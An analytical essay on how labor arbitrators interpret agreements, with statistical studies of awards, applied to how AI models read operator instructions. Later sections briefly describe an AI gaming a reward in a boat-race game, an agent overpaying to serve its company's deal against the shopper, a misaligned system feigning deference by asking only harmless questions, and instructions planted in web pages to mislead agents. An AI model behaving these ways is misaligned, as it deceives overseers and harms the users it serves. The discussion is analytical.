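Weber (1976), in *CP Equipment Co. v. Intern. Ass'n of Machinists*, upheld an award that relied on past practice. The agreement let employees bump (take over another job by seniority) "when laid off." Employees had been free to accept the layoff and bump later, but in 1975 the company began requiring them to bump at once. The agreement barred the arbitrator from adding to its terms and from relying on past practice "where the situation is covered by the language of this Agreement." The arbitrator found that the language did not specify when an employee had to bump, so he followed the practice. Weber agreed that "when laid off" could mean either the moment of the layoff or the whole layoff period.

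The courts set aside the *Torrington* award on paid time off to vote, which also relied on past practice. The machinists' arbitrator had used practice to choose between two meanings of a phrase, but the *Torrington* arbitrator had no such phrase to interpret and gave employees a benefit that the union had failed to win.

Other cases are much harder to decide. In *Operative Plasterers' & Cement Masons' Int'l Ass'n v. Pullman Shared Sys. Tech*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, two unions claimed the same fireproofing work at a BP plant in Indiana. Under their agreement, the umpire was normally supposed to give local practice over the past ten years more weight than an earlier official decision. The umpire followed a 2004 decision that let the employer choose between these two unions, "notwithstanding the text," explaining that other arbitrators had consistently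 applied it without regard to local practice. The judge thought he might have ruled differently, but enforced the award because the umpire was at least arguably interpreting the agreement.

Judges can also disagree about whether an award falls within an arbitrator's discretion. Kramer describes a dispute at Jones Dairy Farm, where an arbitrator barred the company from contracting out janitorial work. The appeals court first set the award aside, then enforced it on rehearing.

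Courts ask whether the arbitrator was interpreting the agreement, not whether the interpretation was correct. Judicial review is therefore a weak protection against an arbitrator who imposes personal views, because a careful arbitrator can usually present those views as a reading of some clause.

### Guessing what people usually want

Judges have less freedom when they interpret an agreement themselves. *M&G Polymers v. Tackett* (2015) began when a polyester company told retired employees they would have to pay part of their health care costs. The retirees claimed their agreement had promised them free care for life. It had promised a full company contribution, but the duration was unclear. An appeals court ruled for the retirees, relying on a presumption from its earlier cases that unions and employers usually mean such benefits to last through retirement.

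The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that presumption. The appeals court had based it on assumptions about what employers and unions generally want, not on evidence about these parties, and ordinary contract law does not favor one side in this way. The Court sent the case back rather than ruling that the retirees had to lose. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out in a concurring opinion that if the agreement was ambiguous, outside evidence could still show that the benefits were for life.

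No arbitrator had interpreted the agreement in *Tackett*, so the decision did not change the deference that courts owe to awards. But its reasoning suggests a useful test for anyone reconstructing intent, which is whether the conclusion depends on evidence about the particular parties. Goldberg's guess relied partly on evidence from the two sides, while the appeals court's presumption would have been the same whatever these parties had said to each other. The reserved-rights theory is open to a similar objection if an arbitrator uses it as evidence of what a particular union accepted. Some defaults are still acceptable, since the Court itself kept the traditional rule that obligations normally end when the agreement does.

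### Decisions that nobody can argue about

Fuller worried less about how much discretion arbitrators had than about whether the parties could influence its use. He thought a decision is judicial when each side is guaranteed a chance to present evidence and arguments for a ruling in its favor. So an arbitrator can properly raise doubts at the hearing, even if that seems unlike a judge, because the parties can respond, but cannot properly decide on grounds they have never heard.

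Some problems make this kind of participation almost impossible. A New Yorker named Timken left a collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares." The value of each painting to a museum depended on which others it received, so moving one could require changes throughout the division. The museums reached an agreement, but in court they could not have argued against every possible division. Fuller called such problems "polycentric," or many-centered. An arbitrator faces one if an employer and union set aside money to correct a plant's whole wage structure but cannot agree on how to divide it, since a bigger raise for one job leaves less for the rest.

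Shulman dealt with a problem of this kind at Ford. Several trades had overlapping duties, and each award about who should do a job threatened to unsettle the others. He let the cases accumulate and encouraged the parties to look for a solution until they agreed to merge the trades into one. Fuller accepted that such cases might need special methods, but preferred to have the arbitrator show a draft award to an adviser from each side before making it final.

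Fuller opposed mediation by the arbitrator in ordinary cases. Suppose an arbitrator is about to reinstate a fired employee but first explores a settlement. In private, the arbitrator learns that some union leaders consider the employee a troublemaker and would like him gone. If the settlement fails, the arbitrator has to forget this before ruling, and the employee may never know that anyone said it. This is a serious objection to Taylor's approach, because a solution that satisfies the company and the union can still be unfair to the person who filed the grievance.

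### What made discretion tolerable

Employers and unions chose a particular arbitrator together, so they did not have to trust arbitrators in general, and neither side had to accept someone it thought was biased. Shulman emphasized that they could also "readily dispense with" the arbitrator.

The power to remove arbitrators can also bias their decisions. Paul Hays, a federal judge, argued in a 1966 book that people whose income depends on pleasing the parties will decide some cases with their next job in mind. *Ideology, Law, and Labor Arbitration* replied that every system of adjudication has a similar risk and that arbitration has safeguards against it. Since both sides have to accept the arbitrator, systematically favoring one is a poor way to get work. But this gives arbitrators a reason to look balanced, whether or not their decisions are right. It also doesn't help an employee when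 the union and the employer would both be content to see that employee lose.

According to Shulman, a written opinion either shows the parties that the arbitrator applied their agreement or convinces them that they need a new arbitrator. It also helps supervisors and employees handle the next case. He thought the greater danger was writing too much, because an arbitrator who went beyond the dispute would be regulating the parties' affairs without their consent.

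An employer and union can agree on different words if they dislike an arbitrator's reading, but whichever side benefits from the award will want something in return. Fuller cites the arbitrator William Simkin's impression that parties seldom change what an award has established. Fuller suggests that people think an impartial decision is right in a way that a compromise is not. So an arbitrator cannot assume that the parties will soon correct a mistake.

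These safeguards work best when the parties keep dealing with the same arbitrator. Shulman could delay a decision at Ford because he would be there when the next case arose, and the company and union could see how he used the delay. Garrett admitted that sending the contracting dispute back to the parties might not have worked if he had been hired for that case alone.

### Discretion over "day" and "only"

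An arbitrator who shared Taylor's view might look for a result both sides would accept, even if neither meaning of "day" in Mittenthal's overtime clause would produce it. For example, a premium for early starts that a supervisor orders, but not for those an employee requests, may suit everyone better than either reading. An arbitrator who shared Braden's view would pick a reading or rule against the union on the burden of proof, and leave the parties to negotiate anything more elaborate. Shulman would have asked how each reading would work in practice. The calendar-day reading would let a supervisor avoid the premium by scheduling long shifts across midnight, and the work-day reading would require the payroll office to track when each employee's day regularly begins.

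The support assistant's instruction to answer questions about "billing, refunds and account access only" looks more like a seniority rule than a just-cause clause, because the operator chose a fixed list over a general standard such as "questions a customer needs answered." An assistant that treated the list as a set of examples would undo that choice. The assistant still has to decide what "account access" includes. If it assumes that every company wants to keep its customers happy, it makes the same kind of guess that the Supreme Court rejected in *Tackett*. But as in Shulman's overtime case, refusing to answer is not neutral either. The customer may cancel and lose the data.

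The operator can replace the assistant or rewrite the instruction in minutes, without bargaining with anyone. That could make a fair amount of discretion tolerable, provided the operator finds out how the assistant has been using it. But the customer had no part in choosing the assistant and cannot remove it.

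## Statistical studies of arbitrators and their awards

Published awards show that an argument sometimes wins, but not how often it wins or whether another arbitrator would have accepted it. They are also a small share of all awards, only 4 percent according to an estimate repeated in *Policy Capturing Exercise on Labor Arbitrators* (Lambert, 1979), a master's thesis at the U.S. Air Force Institute of Technology. Several researchers have tried to learn more using statistics.

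### Which awards reach print

*How Representative Are Published Decisions* (Stieber, Block and Corbitt, 1984) compared 759 published awards from across the United States with 454 unpublished ones from Michigan. All the awards concerned firings, which are the most common subject of arbitration and usually have a clear winner. The published awards came from two commercial publishers, the Bureau of National Affairs (BNA), which printed *Labor Arbitration Reports*, and Commerce Clearing House (CCH).

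The two publishers' awards differed from the unpublished awards in opposite directions, and the gaps were larger for some kinds of misconduct. Overall, the differences happened to cancel out, so the published awards looked representative when combined. Arbitrators upheld 43.0 percent of the firings in the published awards and 44.4 percent in the unpublished ones.

| Share of firings upheld | Unpublished | BNA | CCH |
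|---|---|---|---|
| All firings | 44.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| Incompetence or negligence | 39.5% | 84.4% | 25.0% |
| Falsified records | 44.0% | 71.4% | 27.3% |
| Excessive absence | 57.9% | 56.7% | 50.0% |

Some of these percentages rest on only 20 or 30 awards. Still, a lawyer who owned only the BNA volumes could have concluded that employers nearly always win incompetence cases, while one with only the CCH volumes would have concluded the opposite.

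Both publishers said that they ignored who had won and looked for qualities such as clear reasoning and novel issues. Their preference for novelty shows in the figures, where excessive absence accounted for 17.5 percent of the unpublished awards but only 6.2 percent of the published ones. However, the choice of topics explained very little of the difference in outcomes. The parties' power to block publication did not explain much of it either, because arbitrators upheld about the same share of firings whether or not the parties had released the award. The difference therefore seems to have come from the editors' choices, although Stieber and colleagues could not say why.

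The rules on consent also affected which awards were published. The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, a government agency that helps parties find arbitrators, treated a party's silence as consent to publish, while the American Arbitration Association treated silence in private-sector cases as an objection. The Association also sent the publishers only the awards it was publishing itself. About 85 percent of the published awards came from the federal service and 10 percent from the Association, although the Association handled most of the Michigan cases.

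Stieber and colleagues chose to study awards about firings partly because these are more clear-cut than awards about the meaning of a clause, and they warned against applying their results to other subjects. So their figures do not show whether publishers favor, for example, awards based on literal readings or on past practice.

Some evidence suggests that published awards also misrepresent how arbitrators reason. Levinson, O'Connor and Skiba (2021), in *Is Labor Arbitration Lawless?*, collected hundreds of published and unpublished awards from federal court files of 2001 to 2011. The vast majority cited no statute, court decision or other outside legal authority. In an earlier study they describe, only about a third of 100 published awards cited none. Publication may not explain the whole difference, because the samples come from different decades and court files contain only disputes that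 went to court. But anyone who learned about arbitration from published awards would probably think it more like a court than it usually is.

### The same case before 177 arbitrators

Thornton and Zirkel (1990), in *The Consistency and Predictability of Grievance Arbitration Awards*, gave 177 arbitrators the same six hypothetical cases. Three were versions of a dispute about a firing, and three were versions of a dispute about the meaning of a contract. In one version of each dispute, slightly more than 70 percent of the arbitrators chose the same award. In each of the other four, fewer than 57 percent did.

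Agreement among the arbitrators was low. If 57 percent choose the most common award, two arbitrators picked at random will agree at most 51 percent of the time (0.57² + 0.43²), and less often if the rest are divided among several awards. Even if 70 percent choose it, two will agree at most 58 percent of the time. The arbitrators' age, gender, education and experience did not explain the disagreement.

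Hypothetical cases may make arbitrators seem less consistent than they are, because the cases leave out the hearing, where an arbitrator can question witnesses and learn how a workplace operates. On the other hand, everyone in the experiment had the same facts, while in real disputes two arbitrators might also disagree about what happened.

Stieber and colleagues looked at ten arbitrators who had each decided at least 15 of the cases in their sample. Eight showed no significant tendency to favor either side once the researchers had allowed for other factors. That suggests more consistency in how often arbitrators favor each side, but not necessarily in how they would decide a given case, because two arbitrators can each uphold 40 percent of firings and still disagree about which ones to uphold.

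Their results on experience have a similar weakness. They treated members of the National Academy of Arbitrators as the experienced group. In the unpublished awards, members upheld 39.5 percent of firings and other arbitrators upheld 52.8 percent. But the two groups had heard different cases, and when Thornton and Zirkel gave every arbitrator the same cases, experience made no difference. Employers and unions still prefer experienced arbitrators. In *The predictability of grievance arbitration awards*, Thornton and Zirkel contrast this preference with the evidence that experience has little effect on awards.

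People who take part in arbitration can still often predict the result. Lambert describes a study by Donald Petersen, who asked union representatives and labor lawyers to forecast about 400 awards. Of the 192 cases the union side expected to win after the hearings, it won 146, and of the 130 it expected to lose, it lost 111. Lambert took this as evidence that arbitrators are consistent with one another, but the forecasters cited the particular arbitrator's earlier decisions as one reason for their predictions. Someone who knows how two arbitrators usually decide can predict both, even if they regularly disagree with each other.

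### Lawyers, briefs and delay

Mittenthal believed arbitration had become more like a court. Zirkel and Krahmal, in *Creeping Legalism in Grievance Arbitration*, tested a related claim with the federal mediation service's figures from the early 1970s to the late 1990s. They plotted each measure against time and checked whether the trend was larger than chance would produce.

Cases took longer overall, arbitrators charged for more days, and the parties filed more briefs after the hearing. The use of transcripts did not rise steadily, and the time from hearing to award, which was 49 days in 1970, had no upward trend over 26 years. The extra delay therefore came before the hearing, a stage that already took 197 of the 246 days from grievance to award in 1970.

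Zirkel and Krahmal also report American Arbitration Association figures showing that lawyers were used more often. Between 1981 and 1989, the share of cases in which the employer used a lawyer rose from 70 to 82 percent, and the share for unions rose from 47 to 54 percent. The share of cases with briefs rose from 48 to 69 percent.

These figures fit Mittenthal's account, but they measure procedure. A lawyer can devote a long brief to bargaining history or past practice, so more briefs do not mean more literal awards. Delay before the hearing is an even weaker sign of legalism, because busy schedules could cause it.

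Lawyers may affect who wins. Stieber and colleagues found that a side did better when it had a lawyer and its opponent did not, while results were much the same whether both sides had lawyers or neither did. Their analysis controlled for the publisher, the arbitrator and several facts about the employee, but not for the strength of the case. If unions save their lawyers for firings they think they can overturn, they would win more of those cases even if the lawyers made no difference.

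### Which arguments win

No study seems to have recorded which canon or type of evidence each arbitrator relied on and compared that with the outcome. Such a study would be the most useful one for choosing between approaches, but its findings would be hard to interpret because an arbitrator may choose the canon after choosing the winner.

Lambert came closest. He read the facts and arguments of each case and scored seven considerations from −2 (strongly for the union) to +2 (strongly for the company). These included clear language, past practice, negotiating history and business efficiency. He then looked for the weights that best predicted the awards.

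One set of 31 cases, each decided by a different arbitrator, came from a textbook. Efficiency had the largest weight, 0.56, followed by clear language at 0.43. The weight for past practice was only 0.13 and was not statistically significant. Negotiating history did not come up in any of the cases. The model classified 74 percent of the awards correctly, compared with 55 percent for always guessing that the company would win. In 24 cases decided by a single arbitrator, Saul Wallen, clear language had the largest weight, and past practice and negotiating history also counted. The model classified 92 percent of his awards correctly.

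Lambert's evidence is too weak to show that past practice rarely persuades arbitrators. He tested his model on the same few cases he had used to build it, which makes any model look better than it is. He was also not a trained arbitrator, and he sometimes saw Wallen's decision before he had finished scoring the case.

One of Lambert's examples shows how much depended on the scoring. A paper company ordered some employees to come in early on Monday to start the machines. The union said the company had always asked for volunteers, but Lambert scored past practice as +2 for the company, partly because early start-ups were common throughout the industry. Someone who distinguished the industry's custom from this plant's practice might have scored it for the union.

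### Judges and arbitrators reading the same kind of clause

Horton (2026), in *Do Arbitrators Follow the Law?*, had an advantage over these researchers because the Supreme Court had recently said how to answer the question he studied. His cases involved contracts between companies and their employees, consumers or other businesses, rather than union agreements. The contracts sent disputes to arbitration without clearly saying whether one person could bring a class action on behalf of many. In *Lamps Plus* (2019), the Court held that neither silence nor ambiguity is enough to show that the parties agreed to class arbitration.

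Horton collected 42 court decisions and 26 arbitration awards from the years after *Lamps Plus*. None of the courts allowed a class action, but seven of the arbitrators (27 percent) did. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It was larger before *Lamps Plus*, when the law was less settled. In an earlier study, Horton found that 2 of 44 courts and 58 of 106 arbitrators had allowed class actions.

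In two cases, casino owners sued the same company over the same clause, which covered "any and all controversies, disputes or claims of any nature." A federal judge in Illinois refused to allow a class action, noting in a few sentences that the clause did not mention class actions. An arbitrator in New York wrote eleven pages and found that the clause "unambiguously" allowed one because it covered every kind of claim.

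Horton concludes that arbitrators sometimes disregard the law, and points out that these arbitrators stood to earn more from a long class case than from a single small claim. But he accepts that many of the awards were honest attempts to apply *Lamps Plus*. In at least one of the seven, the arbitrator also had contract language to interpret that most of the others did not. The contract sent claims to arbitration "on an individual or class basis" and then provided that different employees' claims would be heard separately.

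Losing parties challenged five of the seven awards in court. All five survived because the courts asked only whether the arbitrator had tried to interpret the contract. Because courts review labor awards by the same standard, a low reversal rate does not show that the awards are right. Few labor awards are reviewed at all. On St. Antoine's figures, at most about 1,050 a year reached a court.

### Agreement and correctness

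When arbitrators disagree about a case that has one right answer, some of them must be wrong. If no more than 57 percent choose any one award, at least 43 percent are wrong. Even when they all agree, they may be making the same mistake.

A hundred careful readers of the ASARCO agreement would probably all have said that new employees got no copper bonus. More readers would not have helped, because they would all have lacked the evidence that changed the arbitrator's mind. Readers with the same training can also share an error. If every arbitrator in a survey had learned to treat a list as complete, they would all read Aaron's seniority clause as excluding overtime, whatever its drafters intended.

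Agreement among readers is more informative under the objective test, which asks what a reasonable person in the parties' position would take the words to mean. If 90 percent of the employees and supervisors at Mittenthal's plant thought that "day" meant a calendar day, their agreement would be good evidence for the employer. The same answer from 90 percent of arbitrators who had never seen the plant would be weaker evidence.

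### Disputes that never reach an award

The disputes that employers and unions settle themselves differ from the ones they leave to an arbitrator. Estreicher, Heise and Sherwyn similarly argue in *Evaluating Employment Arbitration* that employment lawsuits decided at trial do not represent employment claims in general.

Suppose there are 1,000 disputes over what a clause means, and in 900 of them the wording is clear enough that one side gives in. The other 100 go to arbitration, where the wording settles only 20. Someone who read only the awards would conclude that plain meaning works 20 percent of the time, although it resolved 920 of the 1,000 disputes. Past practice can look weak for the same reason. When everybody remembers a practice the same way, the dispute is usually settled on the shop floor and never reaches an arbitrator.

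Selection also makes it hard to learn much from how often each side wins. If arbitrators began reading agreements more literally, employers and unions would notice and start settling the cases whose outcome was now clear from the wording. Each side might still win about half of the remaining cases.

But not every case that reaches an arbitrator is close. In Petersen's study, the union side thought that only 74 of about 400 cases could go either way. St. Antoine suggests that people arbitrate the others partly because even a hopeless grievance lets employees or managers "blow off steam" and have their day in court. Arbitrated cases are therefore a mix of hard questions and easier ones that somebody did not want to drop, and editors select the published awards from that mix.

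One way around this problem is to study workplaces instead of awards. In Illinois in 1958, Milton Derber, W. Ellison Chalmers and Ross Stagner examined gaps between what contracts provided and what people did. Such research can include clauses that nobody has taken to arbitration.

### What the published awards can support

None of these studies show whether literalism, intent reconstruction or past practice works best. To find out, researchers would have to give similar disputes to arbitrators who used different approaches and then follow the parties. They could check whether both sides thought the award matched their bargain and whether the clause caused fewer grievances afterward.

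A single published award is enough to show that an approach can fail in a particular way, as ASARCO does for literalism and the withdrawn-proposal cases do for bargaining history. Several awards can show what evidence an arbitrator needed for an approach to be reliable. But the number of published awards that favor an approach does not measure its success rate.

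## Whether arbitrators' rules can be carried over to AI

Arbitration awards show what evidence arbitrators need to read an agreement reliably. That helps with AI only if a model reading an instruction is doing a similar enough job. Lawyers and computer scientists have argued that AI developers can learn about interpretation from contracts, judges and the law in general. No published work seems to have argued this about labor arbitration.

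### Incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared contracts with reward functions, the scoring rules that developers use to train some AI systems. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what should happen in every situation, and almost nobody can write one. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers can't think of everything, adding detail takes effort, and they don't know how to express some goals in a form that a system can learn. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system went in circles around the targets without finishing the race.

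People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply terms that the contract leaves out. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The worker walks around it because one of those unwritten terms is not to break things. A robot trained only to move boxes would ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will also need to draw on norms from outside their instructions. They don't think developers can simply build in one community's norms, because the right answer depends on the situation. For example, the vase matters much less if the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need.

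This is close to Cox's "common law of the shop," and system prompts are incomplete for many of the same reasons labor agreements are. But a reward function shapes a system during training, while a system prompt is text a trained model has to interpret. Today's models already know that people dislike broken vases. They are more likely to lack a specific fact that general norms cannot supply, such as whether an operator wants its technical staff to handle data exports.

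### Judges, precedents and principles

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2025) argues that models are "closely analogous to judges." Both apply general language to cases its drafters did not foresee, and both extend patterns from the past, which judges find in precedents and models find in their training data. Caputo worries that a principle such as "be fair" leaves the model to decide what fairness means, and proposes having members of the public discuss concrete cases, then using their decisions as fixed points for later ones. Arbitrators have given "just cause" a meaning in much the same way. Caputo also cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who warned that canons can reduce uncertainty but not remove it, because they are rules that also need interpreting.

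*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field but does not mention labor arbitration. It describes how developers can train AI systems to obey the content of legal rules, to use legal methods of interpretation, or to follow legal models of relationships, such as the one between a person and a representative. In one example, a system prompt tells a model to "respect privacy," and a user asks it to work out from public information who runs some anonymous social media accounts. Kolt and colleagues would have the model look at similar past cases and consider the purpose of the instruction.

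That is sensible, but it doesn't settle the answer, because the operator may have wanted to protect people from being identified, or only to keep its customers' records safe. An interpreter who looks for a purpose can pick the wrong one, as in the NCR award on subcontracting.

Kolt and colleagues base their case for law mainly on its legitimacy, since accountable public institutions make the law in a democracy. Labor arbitrators lack this kind of legitimacy because their authority comes from private contracts. But this makes a model's position closer to an arbitrator's than to a judge's. A system prompt is also a private text, its reader acts under someone else's authority, and it stays in force while circumstances change. The reasons for borrowing from arbitrators are therefore practical, and they weaken wherever a model's circumstances differ from an arbitrator's.

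### Deciding before anything has happened

Arbitrators interpret an agreement after a dispute has arisen. When Jacobs interpreted the sick-leave clause at Greenway Coleraine, the employees had already retired, both sides knew what was at stake, and each had argued its case. A model usually has to interpret an instruction before the consequences are known, and no one argues for the other possible readings.

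But supervisors and shop stewards also have to act before an arbitrator rules. They apply the agreement every day, and past awards help them do it. They can treat a specific clause as an exception to a general one without a hearing, and so can a model. Rules that depend on testimony about negotiations are much less useful to a reader who has no witnesses.

Timing also changes how much harm a mistake does. An arbitrator can choose the more likely of two readings and order back pay if the employer got it wrong. But suppose an AI agent is 90 percent sure that "clear out the old project files" means deleting them. If a correct guess saves the user five minutes and a wrong one destroys ten hours of work, deleting the files saves 4.5 minutes on average but loses an average of 60. The agent should ask, or move the files somewhere safe, even though its reading is probably right. The canons don't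 include this calculation, so a model that follows them must also do it.

### Serving the people who wrote the text

An employer and a union both have a say in choosing their arbitrator, who is neutral between them, whereas a model serves the people who instruct it. Goldberg had to work out what both the Postal Service and its union would have accepted, but a model interpreting a system prompt can usually just consider what the operator wanted.

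A problem arises when the operator and the user want different things. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine a shopper who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and chooses the higher price because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human representative who did this would violate the duty of loyalty, which requires them to act for the benefit of the person they represent. The shopper's instruction allowed either purchase, so reading it literally does not protect the shopper.

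Developers deal with some of these conflicts by ranking operators and users. The shopping example suggests that users also need some protections that don't depend on how a model interprets an instruction. Most unclear lines in a system prompt involve no conflict of interest, so this doesn't mean the model should be neutral about all of them.

### Instructions that nobody negotiated

Much of an arbitrator's best evidence comes from bargaining, as in the Missoula police case, but a system prompt normally has no bargaining history. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that designers don't bargain with machines over rewards, so economists' explanations of strategic gaps in contracts are harder to apply.

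Instructions with a single author are also easier to interpret in some ways. They are less likely to hide a disagreement. Arbitrators ignore private intentions partly to protect the other side, which agreed only to what it could see. A user who has never seen the system prompt hasn't relied on its wording, so the model can give more weight to what the operator probably meant. Arbitrators also have some experience with texts written by one side, such as the Border Patrol's schedule of penalties.

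Most prompts are short, which may be a bigger problem than the lack of bargaining. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article on using AI to fill gaps in contracts between people, compares a contract to a radio signal with enough redundancy for a listener to rebuild what was lost. Hornberger could work out the meaning of "scheduled" partly because another article in the agreement used "schedule," but a model given a one-line system prompt has nothing to compare the line with.

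### Asking the author

An arbitrator can question witnesses, but by then each side has a reason to remember the meaning that helps it. A model can sometimes ask the author before there is any dispute. If a user wants a "biweekly" meeting, asking which meaning they intend will settle the matter better than any rule of interpretation. Kolt and colleagues point out that the law sometimes requires human representatives to seek clarification too. Many of the arbitrators' rules substitute for a question they can no longer usefully ask, so a model that can easily get a reliable answer should often ask first.

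An AI often can't get an answer by asking what an instruction means. The operator is usually absent, the user doesn't know what the operator meant, and people may not know what they want. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) examined 100 sessions between users and AI agents and found that 56 percent of the initial instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. A user may know a requirement and forget to mention it, or may discover it only after seeing a result. The figure doesn't show how many of these requirements the AI could have learned by asking, but asking helps little if the user doesn't know the answer yet.

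An evaluator would also have to look at what a system asks about, not just how often it asks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an advanced system's willingness to seek human input might be a sign that its goals match people's. But a system with different goals could ask about harmless choices and go ahead without asking when people would have stopped it.

### Text planted to mislead

In arbitration, one party can present a misleading document, but the other can challenge it. A model may read web pages, emails and files that nobody has checked, and attackers plant instructions in such text. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an agent's sources include pages its user never sees, such as a seller's website. The agent can therefore act on information the user would have rejected.

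Arbitrators establish what belongs to the agreement before interpreting it. St. Antoine notes that handwritten terms normally outrank printed ones, but only if initials or something else shows that they are part of the contract. A model should likewise work out who wrote a passage, and whether that person may give it instructions, before interpreting the passage. If a customer pastes in an email saying "the company treats exports as account access," that is a claim by whoever wrote the email and does not show what the operator intended.

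Planted text also weakens one argument against literalism. Corbin and Traynor thought that nobody can understand a contract's words without knowing the circumstances. That may be true, but each extra source gives an attacker another place to invent a purpose or a past practice, so a model that reads only the system prompt is harder to mislead. To benefit from context, a model must choose its sources more carefully than an arbitrator, who can count on the opposing party to expose a false one.

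### One habit in millions of conversations

An arbitrator's mistake usually affects one employer and one union, but a popular model that reads the word "only" too strictly may do so for thousands of operators at once. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which concerns AI agents in software engineering, observes that people have always written incomplete specifications. It argues that agents now search quickly and systematically for ways to exploit an omission, and that wide deployment now spreads the resulting failures.

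On the other hand, arbitrators could be more consistent, since they often disagreed when Thornton and Zirkel gave them identical cases. If a model reads lists the same way every time, an operator who knows this can write lists accordingly, and a developer can correct a bad habit everywhere with one update. But somebody has to notice the habit first, and while a union that dislikes a reading can file a grievance, a customer who gets an unhelpful refusal may leave without reporting it.

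Repetition is a particular problem for guesses about what people usually want. Suppose 70 percent of companies with a prompt like the support assistant's would welcome help with data exports. A model that always helps will be right more often than one that always refuses, but it will be wrong every time for the other 30 percent until they change their prompts. This makes the Supreme Court's objection in *Tackett* more important for a model than for a single arbitrator. The model should drop the general assumption as soon as it has evidence about the operator it is working for.

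Applying a rule without exception can cause trouble even when the rule is good. Kolt and colleagues note that most laws are written for people with human limits and for imperfect enforcement. A self-driving car that never broke the speed limit, even in a medical emergency, would disrupt a practice the public accepts. Arbitrators' canons likewise developed among people who set them aside when the result looks silly. A model that always applied a canon would follow a stricter rule than the arbitrators did.

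### The employee's side of the comparison

A reader who has to act first, serves one side and can ask questions resembles an employee more than an arbitrator. An employee has to respond to a supervisor's order, and someone else decides later whether it was right.

Shulman wrote in a 1944 Ford award that an "industrial plant is not a debating society." Letter Carrier Connection's *Insubordination* describes the line as embedded in every labor arbitrator's mind. Under the accompanying rule, "obey now, grieve later," employees who think an order violates the agreement normally have to follow it and file a grievance afterward. Work continues in the meantime, and an employee who wins the grievance gets compensation for any loss.

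St. Antoine sets out the exceptions. Employees may refuse an order that they reasonably believe is illegal, unethical or immoral, or that would put someone in imminent danger. They may also refuse if obeying would cause them immediate and substantial harm that no later remedy could repair. None of these exceptions applies if there is another practical way to resolve the matter, such as calling a higher manager or a government inspector.

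In one case, a hotel fired a mechanic who had been told to clean part of a roof with no railing, in freezing temperatures and high winds. The mechanic tried twice, then reported that the work was unsafe. The arbitrator found no just cause for the firing. In another, a pilot refused to start a flight because it would have meant being on duty too long under the federal aviation agency's interpretation of its rules. The airline thought that interpretation was wrong, but the arbitrator held that the pilot's reasonable belief was enough. A third employee refused to sign a form giving the employer access to all her medical records. The arbitrator sided with her, and St. Antoine adds that a grievance could not have restored her privacy.

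Under the rule, a model would carry out a clear instruction that seems unwise but harmless, and state its objection. The exceptions carry over too, but they only permit refusal. The mechanic, for example, could come down from the roof but could not close the hotel. A model needs that limit because planted text might convince it that an ordinary instruction is dangerous, and a mistaken refusal is usually easier to recover from than a mistaken attempt to prevent harm.

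The "grieve later" rule carries over less well. A model has no grievance procedure, and a bad instruction may harm a customer who doesn't have one either. Obeying first is fair to employees largely because someone can compensate them later. Where nobody could repair the harm, a model has much less reason to obey first. The rule also doesn't help much in interpreting an unclear order.

### What the author wants now

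Agency law deals with unclear orders more directly. It governs agents, who act on behalf of others, called principals. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* quotes the test from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. An agent has authority to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done.

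The agent's authority also covers the steps needed to do the job. In Open Casebook's example, you don't have to tell someone repairing your brakes which socket to use, but your request doesn't authorize them to open a laboratory and invent a new kind of brake.

Riedl and Desai describe a principal who wants a document to arrive by 10 a.m. and allows up to $100 for overnight delivery. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service charges $75. If the Postal Service has recently been unreliable, the agent can reasonably choose UPS. An agent who spends $150 has probably exceeded their authority and would owe the principal $50.

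An arbitrator normally asks what the parties meant when they made the agreement, whereas an agent under agency law must consider what the principal wants when the agent acts. Suppose an operator wrote "billing, refunds and account access only" before its product had an export button. An arbitrator might conclude that "account access" did not include exports. Under the agency test, the assistant would ask whether the operator now wants it to mention the button. It would still have to base its answer on something the operator had said or done, such as adding the button to the assistant's help pages, and not on its own idea of good customer service.

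Riedl and Desai warn that the law restrains human agents by making them liable, and that liability doesn't restrain software. Nobody can make an AI agent pay the extra $50, so its operator would need another safeguard, such as a spending limit the agent cannot exceed.

The test also relies on the vague word "reasonably" and doesn't specify how much weight to give a single word, an old version of the text or a manager's silence. Arbitrators have spent decades on these questions. So their awards are probably most useful to AI developers as guidance on evidence, while the duties of an employee or agent are a better guide to what a model should do with that evidence.

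### Reading unclear instructions against the operator

Some arbitrators refuse to read an unclear clause against the side that drafted it, on the grounds that both sides wrote it or that chance decided which side put it on paper. These objections don't apply to a system prompt, because the operator writes it alone and can test it before using it. If every unclear limit were read in the operator's favor, the operator would have less reason to write clearly.

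The canon could also stop an operator from benefiting from its own vague instructions. Suppose a system prompt says "Help us keep our customers" and a user asks how to cancel. A model that reads the line against the operator might mention a discount, but it would also explain how to cancel. An operator that wanted the assistant to hide the cancellation page would have to say so in the prompt, and its own lawyers might see that instruction.

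The opposing argument is that the canon settles disputes between the parties to a contract, and the user is not a party to the system prompt. An employee who read every unclear order in the way the employer liked least would soon be fired. The canon would also reward users for finding ambiguities, including the users a limit was meant to stop. If a pharmacy's assistant may discuss only "common medicines," someone seeking opioids could argue that they qualify because doctors often prescribe them. Users also write instructions, so a model that applied the canon evenly would read "clean up this folder" in the way the user would like least.

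That result is absurd enough to rule out the canon as a general method, but a narrower rule is easier to defend. A model could require clear words before it reads an instruction as telling it to deceive users or withhold information they urgently need, and the developer might forbid such conduct even if the words were clear. In the data-export example, this rule would support telling the customer that the assistant can't help with exports and that cancelling first might mean losing the data. It would not entitle the customer to full instructions, because an operator can legitimately limit what its assistant covers.

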